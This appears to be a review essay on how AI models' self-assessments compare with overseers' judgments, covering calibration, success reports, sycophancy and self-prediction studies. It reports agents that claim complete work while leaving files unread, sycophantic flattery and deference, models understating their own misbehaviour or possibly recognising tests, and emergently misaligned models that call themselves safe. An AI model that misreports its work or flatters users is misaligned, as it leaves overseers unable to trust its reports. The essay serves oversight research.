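The Apple model's confidence averaged 98.8, and Pandey and colleagues point out that a large ECE follows partly from such a high average. If confidence is always about 99, the ECE is about 99 minus the percentage of right answers, so an ECE of 70.1 implies that the model was right about 29% of the time. Its ECE was the highest of the four models, but none of the models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better than a coin toss would.

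Grading against an answer key can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrased it unexpectedly. But this model would be calibrated only if the grading had made that mistake on nearly every answer.

The researchers then looked for another cue that a user could rely on. They measured 15 visible features, such as length, hedging and readability, in 3,019 high-confidence answers. A classifier trained on these features had an AUROC of 0.55.

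Asking the system the same question five times and withholding the answer when the replies disagreed made the answers it gave more accurate. On a held-out set of factual questions, the share of those answers that were right rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the system answered only 28.2% of the questions.

The model was also overconfident on one task and too cautious on another. It invented confident answers to 69.1% of questions with a false premise, such as those about things that don't exist, but refused 18.4% of harmless requests for a summary. An overseer who corrected for overconfidence on the first task could make the model worse on the second.

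Self-ratings also barely varied in an early study, Moëll's (2024) *Comparing the Efficacy of GPT-4 and Chat-GPT in Mental Health Care*. Moëll, a clinical psychologist, collected both models' replies to 18 requests for psychological advice and scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them. The models then scored their own replies. Moëll defined "overconfidence" as the average self-rating minus the average human score.

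| Model | Self-rating | Psychologist's score | "Overconfidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.02 | 8.29 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT | 8.94 | 6.52 | 2.41 |

The models gave themselves 9 almost every time. If they had always done so, the gaps would have been 0.71 and 2.48, so the gaps differ almost entirely because of the psychologist's scores. Moëll suggests that high overconfidence could indicate that a model is unfit for clinical use, but the low human score already indicated that. The gap also didn't measure calibration, because a 9 for quality isn't a probability. Only one psychologist graded the models, and that psychologist may have been strict.

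### Agents that predict their own success

The evidence is much stronger for agents on long tasks, because researchers can ask an agent for its probability of success and then test its work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

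The researchers also tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, earning $1 for a task it solved and losing $1 for one it failed. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The model saw the results of its earlier attempts, but by the ninth offer every model still predicted success more than half the time. Some, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, nevertheless learned to turn down more offers and made more money.

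The models' decisions were roughly what a rational, somewhat risk-averse agent would choose given the probabilities the models had stated. This suggests that a model's stated confidence is connected to what it does, which matters for anyone who wants to use the gap.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks and estimated their chance of success after each step. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail.

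Kaddour and colleagues had separate sessions of the same model judge finished patches, which gave a full set of measures. The last column shows the Brier score each model would have received by stating its actual success rate every time.

| Model | Mean prediction | Success rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier for a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
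| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three models did far worse than the constant guess. Reading the patch didn't seem to help. For each model, sessions that saw only the task and the existing code were slightly better at ranking successes above failures, though the differences were too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer.

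Estimates made while the work was in progress show that an average gap can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The true rate was 27%, so at some point the average gap was about zero. But the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same period, because its confidence dropped by 46 points on patches that worked and by only 38 on those that didn't.

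This is the opposite of the drift that Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models. Those models judged their own work in the original conversation, which may have made them more generous, but the models and tasks also differed.

Search agents show similar overconfidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long searches had a mean confidence of 77% but went on to succeed only 31% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.463, almost exactly the difference between those two figures, so confidence must have been too high in nearly every confidence band. Confidence at the last step was more accurate but still too high.

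Overconfidence on this scale also occurs in mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's results on 87 open conjectures in geometry with the chance it had given itself of resolving each one. The predictions added up to about 54 solutions, but the model found 9. It often mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, but its predictions still separated solved from unsolved conjectures better than chance (AUROC 0.71).

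| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model solved 6 of the 26 conjectures that it rated at 70% or more, and only 3 of the other 61. Its ratings were badly inflated, but someone with a limited budget could still have used them to decide where to start.

### Agents that report success

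Many agents announce that they have finished without stating a probability of success. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder for web-browsing agents. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99% to 100% of the altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those declarations were wrong.

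The altered sites were designed to trick agents, so these failure rates aren't typical. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online purchase, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and stopped without checking the order. Its report was wrong but supported by the evidence it had seen.

Coding agents can likewise rely too much on passing tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database task in which the agent reported that everything was complete after two tests passed, although its code would leave some tables without needed indexes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* suggests that training encourages this, since it gives agents constant feedback on whether code runs and much less on whether the result is what the user wanted.

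Some false reports of success contradict what the agent did, so not all of them reflect miscalibration. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents files to review and found that they left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a report that claimed a complete review or didn't mention the omission. Runs with such reports missed more planted defects than runs that opened every file. But the unread files alone could explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that the false claim is an additional warning sign.

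Developers' own figures mostly concern this second kind of error. Anthropic ran a classifier over Mythos 5.1's training and found that, in a set of environments shared with earlier models, the model's final report clearly contradicted its actions in 0.18% of episodes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on tasks chosen to provoke misleading claims about coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

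A model can have low rates on these tests and still be severely overconfident. An agent can accurately report which tests it ran on a broken patch and still give the patch a 90% chance of being correct. Nothing in that report should trigger Anthropic's classifier.

### Correcting a systematic gap

The gap is most useful when a model does many similar tasks that the overseer can grade. On 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence of 38 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance can't explain it. Once the overseer knows how overconfident the model is, they can allow for it.

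One method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into an estimated success rate. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The ECE would probably be higher on 100 new tasks, where the success rate could easily differ by 5 points.

Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The overseer learns that about 65 of the next 100 patches will fail, but little about which ones.

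To better distinguish good patches from bad ones, the overseer needs new information, not just a better conversion of the existing estimates. Telling the reviewing session to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount on good and bad patches, which a simple correction could have done with less computation. With Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones. That difference would help the overseer tell them apart, but it was not statistically significant for either model.

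Even a perfectly calibrated model produces large gaps on single outputs. If it gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, the gap is −30 points when the answer is right and +70 when it is wrong, so three in ten such answers will have a gap of 70 points.

Training can reduce a model's average calibration error more easily than it can teach the model to judge individual attempts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its task. On simulated household tasks, the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

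An overseer can measure a more meaningful gap on a single task by having the model attempt it repeatedly. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks a model five times to estimate its chance of success before it starts, then compares the average estimate with its success rate over many attempts. If the estimates average 80% and the model succeeds on 2 of 10 attempts, the gap is 60 points, and the model has probably misjudged that task. This gap applies to all ten attempts, including the two that succeeded.

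## Does the gap reveal sycophancy?

A model that misjudges a task is wrong whoever grades it, but a sycophantic model adapts its self-assessment to the grader. The sycophantic model's gap therefore depends on who the grader is and whether the model knows the grader's opinion.

Suppose a user asks a model for honest feedback on a weak business plan, and the model calls the plan excellent. The model then rates the accuracy of its feedback 9 out of 10. The user is delighted and agrees with the rating, but an investor with no stake in the plan rates the feedback 4.

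| Who grades the feedback | Model's rating | Grader's rating | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flattered user | 9 | 9 | About zero |
| A disinterested investor | 9 | 4 | Positive |
| The same investor, whose score the model sees first | Between 4 and 9 | 4 | Smaller, perhaps zero |

The feedback is equally sycophantic in all three rows. In the first, the gap closes because the user likes the flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people respond to more and less sycophantic assistants, notes that people value truthfulness in principle but that their preferences can also reward agreement. An overseer who relies on users' ratings could therefore see the smallest gaps where flattery pleases users most. The investor's rating produces a gap of 5 points, but a model that honestly mistook a weak plan for a good one would produce the same gap.

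Sycophancy can even make the gap negative. If a user says a sound answer looks wrong, the model may lower its own rating to agree, and a fair grader will then rate the answer higher than the model does.

### A model grader that looks for flattery

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight variants of Google's Gemini with 350 prompts designed to elicit flattery or false agreement. The prompts included demands for praise, false premises and requests for help with something unethical. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight variants. It scored each of the 8,830 responses three times for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal, on scales from 1 to 5 where higher is worse.

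Keough also turned the refusal score into a pass-or-fail verdict, which missed most of the flattery. One user wanted support for claiming 90% of a house as a home office. The response began "I can absolutely validate the spirit of your protest". A human rater gave it the worst possible score for sycophancy, but it still passed as a refusal. About 94% of the mildly or moderately sycophantic responses passed. If a grader checks only whether the model refused, the gap will not reflect most flattery.

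Five people then rated 73 of the responses, giving 236 sets of ratings. On average, the Gemini judge scored the responses as 0.45 points more sycophantic and 0.51 points more truthful than the people did. Keough takes this to mean that models can detect their own flattery but not their own factual errors. If that were right, an overseer could trust a model's self-assessment more on tone than on facts.

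But the judge was mostly grading other models' responses. It had written only 1,050 of the 8,830, or 12%. Keough compared its scores with those of DeepSeek V3, a model from another company, and found the Gemini judge 0.34 points harsher on sycophancy. It was 0.48 points harsher on its own responses and 0.54 on those of a sibling, Gemini 3.0 Pro Low. With about 54 responses from each, the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance. The judge seems to grade flattery harshly in general, much as some model graders grade essays harshly.

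The judge may look lenient about facts because of how it used the scale. In the full audit, 94% of its truthfulness scores were the best possible, so it would look lenient beside anyone who used the rest of the scale. No one checked the responses against the facts, so the people's lower scores don't establish that the judge was wrong.

The human ratings are also a weak standard. As disclosed in the paper, Keough was one of the five raters and three others were family members. Pairs of raters agreed poorly on the sycophancy scale, with an average kappa of 0.21. Keough also chose responses on which the judge's three votes disagreed, so the differences of 0.45 and 0.51 may not apply to ordinary responses.

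### When the model sees a score first

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score affects a model's judgment. Eight models rated 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a record of a previous attempt and its score. The previous scores were random numbers below 4, so they contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw the record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell the most, by 0.71 points.

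The models moved only part of the way toward the earlier scores. In a closer test on one text, GPT-4.1's average rating fell roughly a quarter of the way, from 4.25 to 3.82, when the earlier scores averaged about 2.5. A warning to disregard the earlier scores did not reduce the drop. If the model in the business-plan example moved a quarter of the way from 9 to 4, the gap would shrink from 5 points to 3.75 without any improvement in its judgment.

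These models were rating text by another model and had no user to please, so their shift toward the earlier score isn't necessarily sycophancy. The shift would distort the gap either way, and it could also hide the grader's mistakes. When GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, it corrected 21.6% of the errors without seeing the wrong label and 11.3% when it saw the label.

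Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, tested something closer to a self-assessment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, answered 500 school maths problems. Cataneo then gave it an outside estimate of its chance of being right and asked for its confidence in four ways. The table shows the average confidence it reported when the outside estimate was low (about 25%).

| Request | Reported confidence |
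|---|---|
| Report this number | 25% |
| Choose the lower value | 25% |
| Explain the number, then report your confidence | 42% |
| "How confident are you?" | 65% |

With the first wording, the model only had to copy a number, so an overseer cannot learn from its agreement with the outside estimate how it would have rated the answer by itself. When asked naturally, the model reported a figure 40 points higher, and its confidence had almost no correlation with the estimate. The same model's self-assessment can therefore match the overseer's judgment or be nearly unrelated to it, depending on the wording.

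Cataneo blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding responses people prefer. To show this, the study would need to compare the chat model with the base model, which hasn't had that training, on the natural question. But its results table has no figure for the base model on that question. When asked to choose the lower value, the base model reported 90% after an outside estimate of 27%, so with that wording it responded less to the estimate than the chat model did.

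Ignoring the estimate wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. Cataneo supplied low, medium and high estimates regardless of whether the answer was right, so accepting a 25% estimate for a correct answer would have made the model's confidence less accurate.

A test on a model with 3 billion parameters can show that the wording matters, but the 40-point difference may not carry over to larger models. Susceptibility doesn't change steadily with size. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, earlier scores had an effect of 0.71 standard deviations on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.67 on the much more capable GPT-4.1, but only 0.02 on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.09 on the one with 70 billion.

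### Comparing the model with itself

An overseer can test for sycophancy more directly by having the model assess the same work twice, once with the user's opinion or personal stake in view and once without. Call the two ratings S₁ and S₀, and the grader's rating O. Then:

S₁ − O = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − O)

The first term on the right is the effect of the user, and the second is the disagreement that would exist without that effect. A gap between the model and a grader includes both, while the comparison within one model measures only the first.

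*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with seven models and 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each model first commented on a post as an account of someone else's actions, then received the same post as a message from a user. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each response implied that the poster was in the wrong, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

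Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld the least criticism. It blamed the poster in 188 of the 200 posts when the poster was a third party, but dropped the criticism in 52 of those cases (27.7%) when talking to the poster. Llama-3.3-70B dropped 81 of 175 criticisms (46.3%). The models rarely shifted in the other direction, so random variation can't explain the pattern.

Measuring the gap with a human grader could have missed this completely. Claude still blamed about 68% of posters when addressing them directly. If a human panel had also blamed 68%, the average gap would have been zero. Qwen-2.5-7B blamed only 58% when the poster was a third party, so the same panel would have found it too lenient even though it had no one to flatter. Li and colleagues similarly criticize studies that use human judgments as the baseline, because models and people often disagree on moral questions for reasons unrelated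 to sycophancy.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. In the first version, the researchers asked the model to comment on the person's actions. In the second, they sent only the post, so some models may have withheld a verdict because nobody had asked for one. Another test avoids this problem by keeping the request the same and adding only a note about the user's mood. When the note said the user had been lonely, the models withheld criticism more often, by 12.9 percentage points on average. For a joyful user, the increase was 7.8 points.

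The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may give in more or less often. Asking a model how often it gives in is a poor substitute for testing it, because models predict this badly.

### When a user's opinion is evidence

A model that changes its assessment after hearing a user's opinion may be treating the opinion as evidence, or it may be deferring to the user. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by having models estimate the probability of an outcome with no opinion attached, with a named third party's opinion that it would happen, and with the same opinion from the user. If the model treats the opinion only as evidence, the source shouldn't matter much, so any extra movement when the opinion is the user's looks more like deference.

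Models differed widely in how they responded to a third party's opinion and to the user's. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift did not depend on whose opinion it was given. A third party's opinion would raise an estimate of 50% to about 58%, and the user's would raise it to about 60%. Llama-3.2-3B hardly responded to a third party's opinion, but attributing the opinion to the user instead would have moved an estimate of 50% to about 65%. The user-specific effect was about nine times as large in Llama-3.2-3B as in Claude Haiku 4.5, which is another reason not to treat a 3-billion-parameter model as typical. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint at what the user thinks, so their measure could understate sycophancy.

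Another check is whether a model agrees more with users who claim expertise, since an expert's opinion is better evidence than a beginner's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and that whether users claimed to be beginners or advanced made little difference. That looks more like deference than learning. But the 63.7% includes cases where the model would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway, so it overstates the effect of the user's opinion. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) adds that models also conform because they are uncertain, which an overseer could mistake for a wish to please.

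Whether a model changes its answer also depends on what the user supplies. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the stance of a user's follow-up message from any answer it offered. In tests on mostly small open models, asking again or telling the model it was right corrected almost none of its errors. Supplying the right answer corrected many errors, and supplying a plausible wrong answer changed many correct answers to wrong ones. A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy would also count the useful corrections.

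Tran also found that the result can depend on how a researcher measures confidence. After a single user message, calibration error fell when calculated from the model's stated confidence but rose when calculated from a measure based on the probability of the words in its answer. Both versions of the comparison therefore need the same confidence measure. They also need the same grading rules, which is why *SyPS* (2026) uses one set of instructions to judge responses to differently worded versions of a question.

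### Whose answer is it?

Some comparisons change the apparent author of the answer as well as the user's opinion, and the two changes can have opposite effects. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed identical answers in either the model's turn or the user's. Six open-weight models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Sycophancy alone would make them more confident in the user's answer. A researcher who moves an answer from one turn to the other could therefore miss sycophancy because this self-attribution bias cancels it.

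Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found signs of deference despite this opposing bias. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model its original answer together with the other model's reasoning. GPT-4.1 chose the rival answer 26.5% of the time when it compared the two side by side, and 36.2% of the time when the rival answer came as a user's objection in the conversation. Six of the other seven models also chose the rival answer more often when it came from a user, while GPT-4o-mini chose it less often.

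Because the questions had known answers, Kim and Khashabi could also count the harmful changes. When GPT-4.1 had been right, it switched to the wrong answer 13.4% of the time in the side-by-side comparison and 23.5% of the time after the user's objection. Sycophancy can thus produce a negative gap, because the model now rejects a correct answer that a competent grader would accept.

The comparison within one model can't detect flattery that doesn't depend on the user. If a model praises every business plan, whoever wrote it, S₁ − S₀ will be zero.

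## Do a model's statements about its conduct describe that model?

A gap between a model's self-assessment and its overseer's judgment can reveal something about that model only if the self-assessment does. Suppose every model's self-reported rate of lying under pressure is 5%. A model that lies 40% of the time then has a gap of 35 points, but its self-report doesn't distinguish it from more honest models, whose self-reports are the same.

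Blandfort and Pawar found in September 2026 that models' predictions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general, with a bias in the model's favour. However, other experiments have found that a model's description of itself changes when training makes the model more harmful.

### What asking the model adds

Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve model configurations: six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low. Seven of the nine evaluations covered knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, and drastic acts such as blackmail. The other two used a simulated airline help desk, where customers demanded things the rules forbade, to measure how often the model broke the rules and how often it passed the customer to a human.

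Each evaluation had between 7 and 33 test conditions, such as the academic subjects in the sycophancy test. The researchers correlated each model's predicted rates with its measured rates across those conditions, then averaged the correlations over models and evaluations. A high correlation means that the model predicted higher rates in the conditions where it misbehaved more. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero.

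| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model, given its measured rates on other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, given the items and asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
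| Other models' predictions about themselves from the items, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

More information raised the correlation, but only to 0.24 even with the exact test items in view. A reader who saw that figure without the other rows might mistake it for evidence of modest self-knowledge.

The question about "capable AI agents in general" is the most important control. If a model had information specific to itself, asking about itself should give better predictions than asking about AI agents in general. With the test items in view, the predictions from asking about itself were worse by 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better.

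A model asked about AI agents might simply imagine what it would do itself, especially since the situation was described to "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore removed "you" from the descriptions and questions, keeping it only in the test items. On their development data, the correlations were then 0.37 for questions about the model and 0.38 for questions about AI agents.

A second control tests whether other models' answers about themselves predict a model's behaviour as well as its own answers do. If so, the model's own answers contain little that is specific to it. The figure of 0.35 somewhat overstates the point, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their random errors. In a fairer comparison, which matches one model's answers with one model's behaviour, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

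The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 tests whether a model can use its own record better than an outsider can. Claude did better, but it may just be a better forecaster, so the researchers had six models read each other's records as well as their own. The correlation averaged 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

### How much was there to know?

If all models behave alike, there is nothing about any one of them to know, and a failure to show self-knowledge means little. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of the variation in a model's behaviour that is its own:

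model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average behaviour. The noise ceiling, c, is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach, given the random error in the measured rates. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model.

The share was only about 4% on the knowledge test, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 97% for rule-breaking at the airline help desk, so that test offered the best chance of detecting self-knowledge. When models could see the test items, their predictions about themselves correlated at 0.11 with their behaviour there, compared with −0.09 for their predictions about AI agents in general. Self-knowledge would produce a difference in that direction, but each correlation rests on seven conditions, and other models' answers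 had a higher correlation, at 0.24. The models also saw only the opening of each conversation, so they had to predict how a long exchange would go as well as their own part in it.

Models' item-based predictions still correlated weakly with their own behaviour after the researchers controlled for what other models' behaviour predicts (correlation 0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20). Demographic bias was one of the two evaluations behind this result, but there the question about AI agents in general predicted behaviour exactly as well as the question about the model. The remaining correlation may therefore come from reading the test items carefully.

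### The favourable shift

Models predicted different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they were given only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items.

Models did not always predict lower rates for themselves. On the knowledge test, where a high rate reflects well on the model, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves than for AI agents when given a description. On demographic bias, where neither direction is flattering, the predictions for themselves and for AI agents were almost the same.

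The two questions seem to call for different kinds of answer. A model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and predict 0% when asked what it would do, but it estimates a frequency when asked what AI agents do. In the rewording experiment, models given the original second-person text predicted exactly 0% for themselves and a higher number for AI agents on 27% of the items, and did the reverse on 3%.

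A model's more favourable answer about itself can be the more accurate one. When models had only a description of the reward hacking test, their predictions for themselves were 2 points too low on average, while their predictions for AI agents were 31 points too high. On PropensityBench, the test of forbidden tools, both predictions were too low, by 42 points for themselves and 35 for AI agents. An overseer who asks about AI agents in general will therefore usually get a less flattering answer, but can't assume it is unbiased. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory, although the interval for the 15-point shift (11 to 19 points) is well above zero.

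The shift creates a positive gap even in models with no unusual problem. On PropensityBench, the smaller models understated their misbehaviour by about 32 points on average in the development data. Replacing their answers with other models' answers about themselves would have given the same gap, so a 32-point gap is ordinary on that test. Every model there also gave itself the same rating, at the end of the scale, denying that it would ever use the forbidden tools. Andric's altruism gap also lacks a comparison with AI in general and may include a similar shared bias.

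### Do larger models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar detected no improvement in self-reports with scale. On the four evaluations where they could compare frontier models with smaller ones, the frontier models' self-reports had correlations only 0.02 higher. But the interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so the result doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

Among the twelve configurations, those that scored higher on the knowledge test tended to predict their own behaviour better from a description (correlation 0.48). With so few configurations, this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). The relationship almost disappeared when the models could see the test items.

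Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in any of the 24 conditions that tested for acts such as blackmail. The researchers had to leave these results out because there was no variation to predict. The models may really be that safe, or they may have recognised the scenarios as tests. None of the controls can show which explanation is right, and if the models did recognise the tests, they may behave differently in ordinary use.

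The researchers wrote down thirteen predictions before scoring the test data. Nine held, one held in part, and three failed. One of the failed predictions concerned self-knowledge. In the development data, models seemed to know something specific about themselves on PropensityBench and the knowledge test, but this advantage disappeared on the test data. The main conclusion still held, though it applies to nine public evaluations and to models with little or no reasoning.

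### Training a model on its own record

A developer could try to teach a model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models (trained them further on a small dataset) to predict their own measured answers to questionnaires about behaviour. They focused on how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This difference varies a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants doesn't help much in predicting it.

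The training improved the predictions, but it also changed the behaviour being predicted. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93, while the behaviour changed by an average of 27 percentage points. For Gemma-4-31B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95, and the behaviour changed by only 5 percentage points.

This drift matters because the training record describes the model as it was before training. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model partly describes how it behaved before training. In their results for Llama, however, the model's predictions correlate more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with the behaviour in the training record (0.74). Either way, an overseer has to measure the model's behaviour again after training before using its predictions.

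The new knowledge was also narrow. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to predict properties of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on these predictions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports about how it behaves across situations barely improved, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model already computes something about its response when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the prediction. A rate across hundreds of situations doesn't appear in any single computation, so the model would have to memorise it. They did not look inside the models to test this explanation.

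### When training makes a model harmful

Researchers find better evidence for self-knowledge when they change a model and check whether its self-description changes too. They often use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then tried to repair each model by training it on correct answers or secure code from the same domain.

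GPT-4.1 scored the harmfulness of ten responses from each model to each of 320 provocative prompts. Only the most harmful of the ten counted, so the scores measure how harmful a model's responses can be rather than its typical behavior.

The models also rated themselves on six scales, such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest, without seeing examples of their own behaviour. They chose between two words, gave a number, and rated their agreement with statements. In a more indirect test, the researchers told the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, then noted which language it used.

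Self-rated misalignment averaged 0.04 in the original models, 0.53 after the harmful training and 0.19 after the repair. It had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harm across all 15 models. The table shows the scores at the three stages, and higher numbers mean more harmful or more misaligned.

| Harmful training data | Model | Measured harm | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | GPT-4.1 | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.01 → 0.69 → 0.06 |
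| Wrong trivia | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 0.67 → 0.26 |
| Wrong trivia | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.09 → 0.65 → 0.14 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.51 → 0.14 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.02 → 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.09 → 0.35 → 0.23 |

The harmful training raised both scores in every model. But after GPT-4.1 nano was repaired by training on correct trivia, its self-rating fell by more than three quarters, while its measured harm fell by less than a fifth. Among the six repaired models, the rank correlation between self-rating and harm is only about 0.4, so much of the overall correlation of 0.79 comes from the large differences between stages. The two scores have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful gap.

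A model trained on wrong trivia might also call itself harmful simply because it has learned to give wrong answers, and "harmful" would be the wrong answer for a normal assistant. This can't easily explain why self-ratings rose clearly, though less, in the models trained on insecure code. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to describe itself as misaligned without examining itself.

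### Harmful models that identify as safe

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), a follow-up study, found that a model's self-description depends on the kind of harmful training it received and on how it is asked. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then showed each resulting model descriptions of a safe AI system and a harmful one and asked which it resembled more.

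Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the harmful description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the safe description every time. Yet the models trained on bad security and legal advice were among the most harmful. When the researchers took the worst of ten responses, it was harmful 97% of the time for the security model and 92% of the time for the legal model. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

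The models that identified as safe also tended not to pick their own harmful responses when asked which of two responses they would be more likely to give. One response was the model's own and the other was invented. The insecure-code model picked its own response 97% of the time when that response was harmless, but 14% of the time when it was harmful. By contrast, the model trained on risky financial advice picked its own harmful responses 99% of the time.

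Even so, the three models that identified as safe rated themselves as more misaligned than the original model had rated itself. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they gave themselves scores of 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 before the training. An overseer who saw only the choice between descriptions would have missed the change. One who saw only a score of 0.28 might have been reassured, although it is seven times the original score.

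Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model which describes itself as misaligned may be playing a character. If training has taught it to respond as a malicious assistant would, it can say that it is malicious without access to its internal states. Its answers could still be useful to an overseer, as long as they change along with its behaviour.

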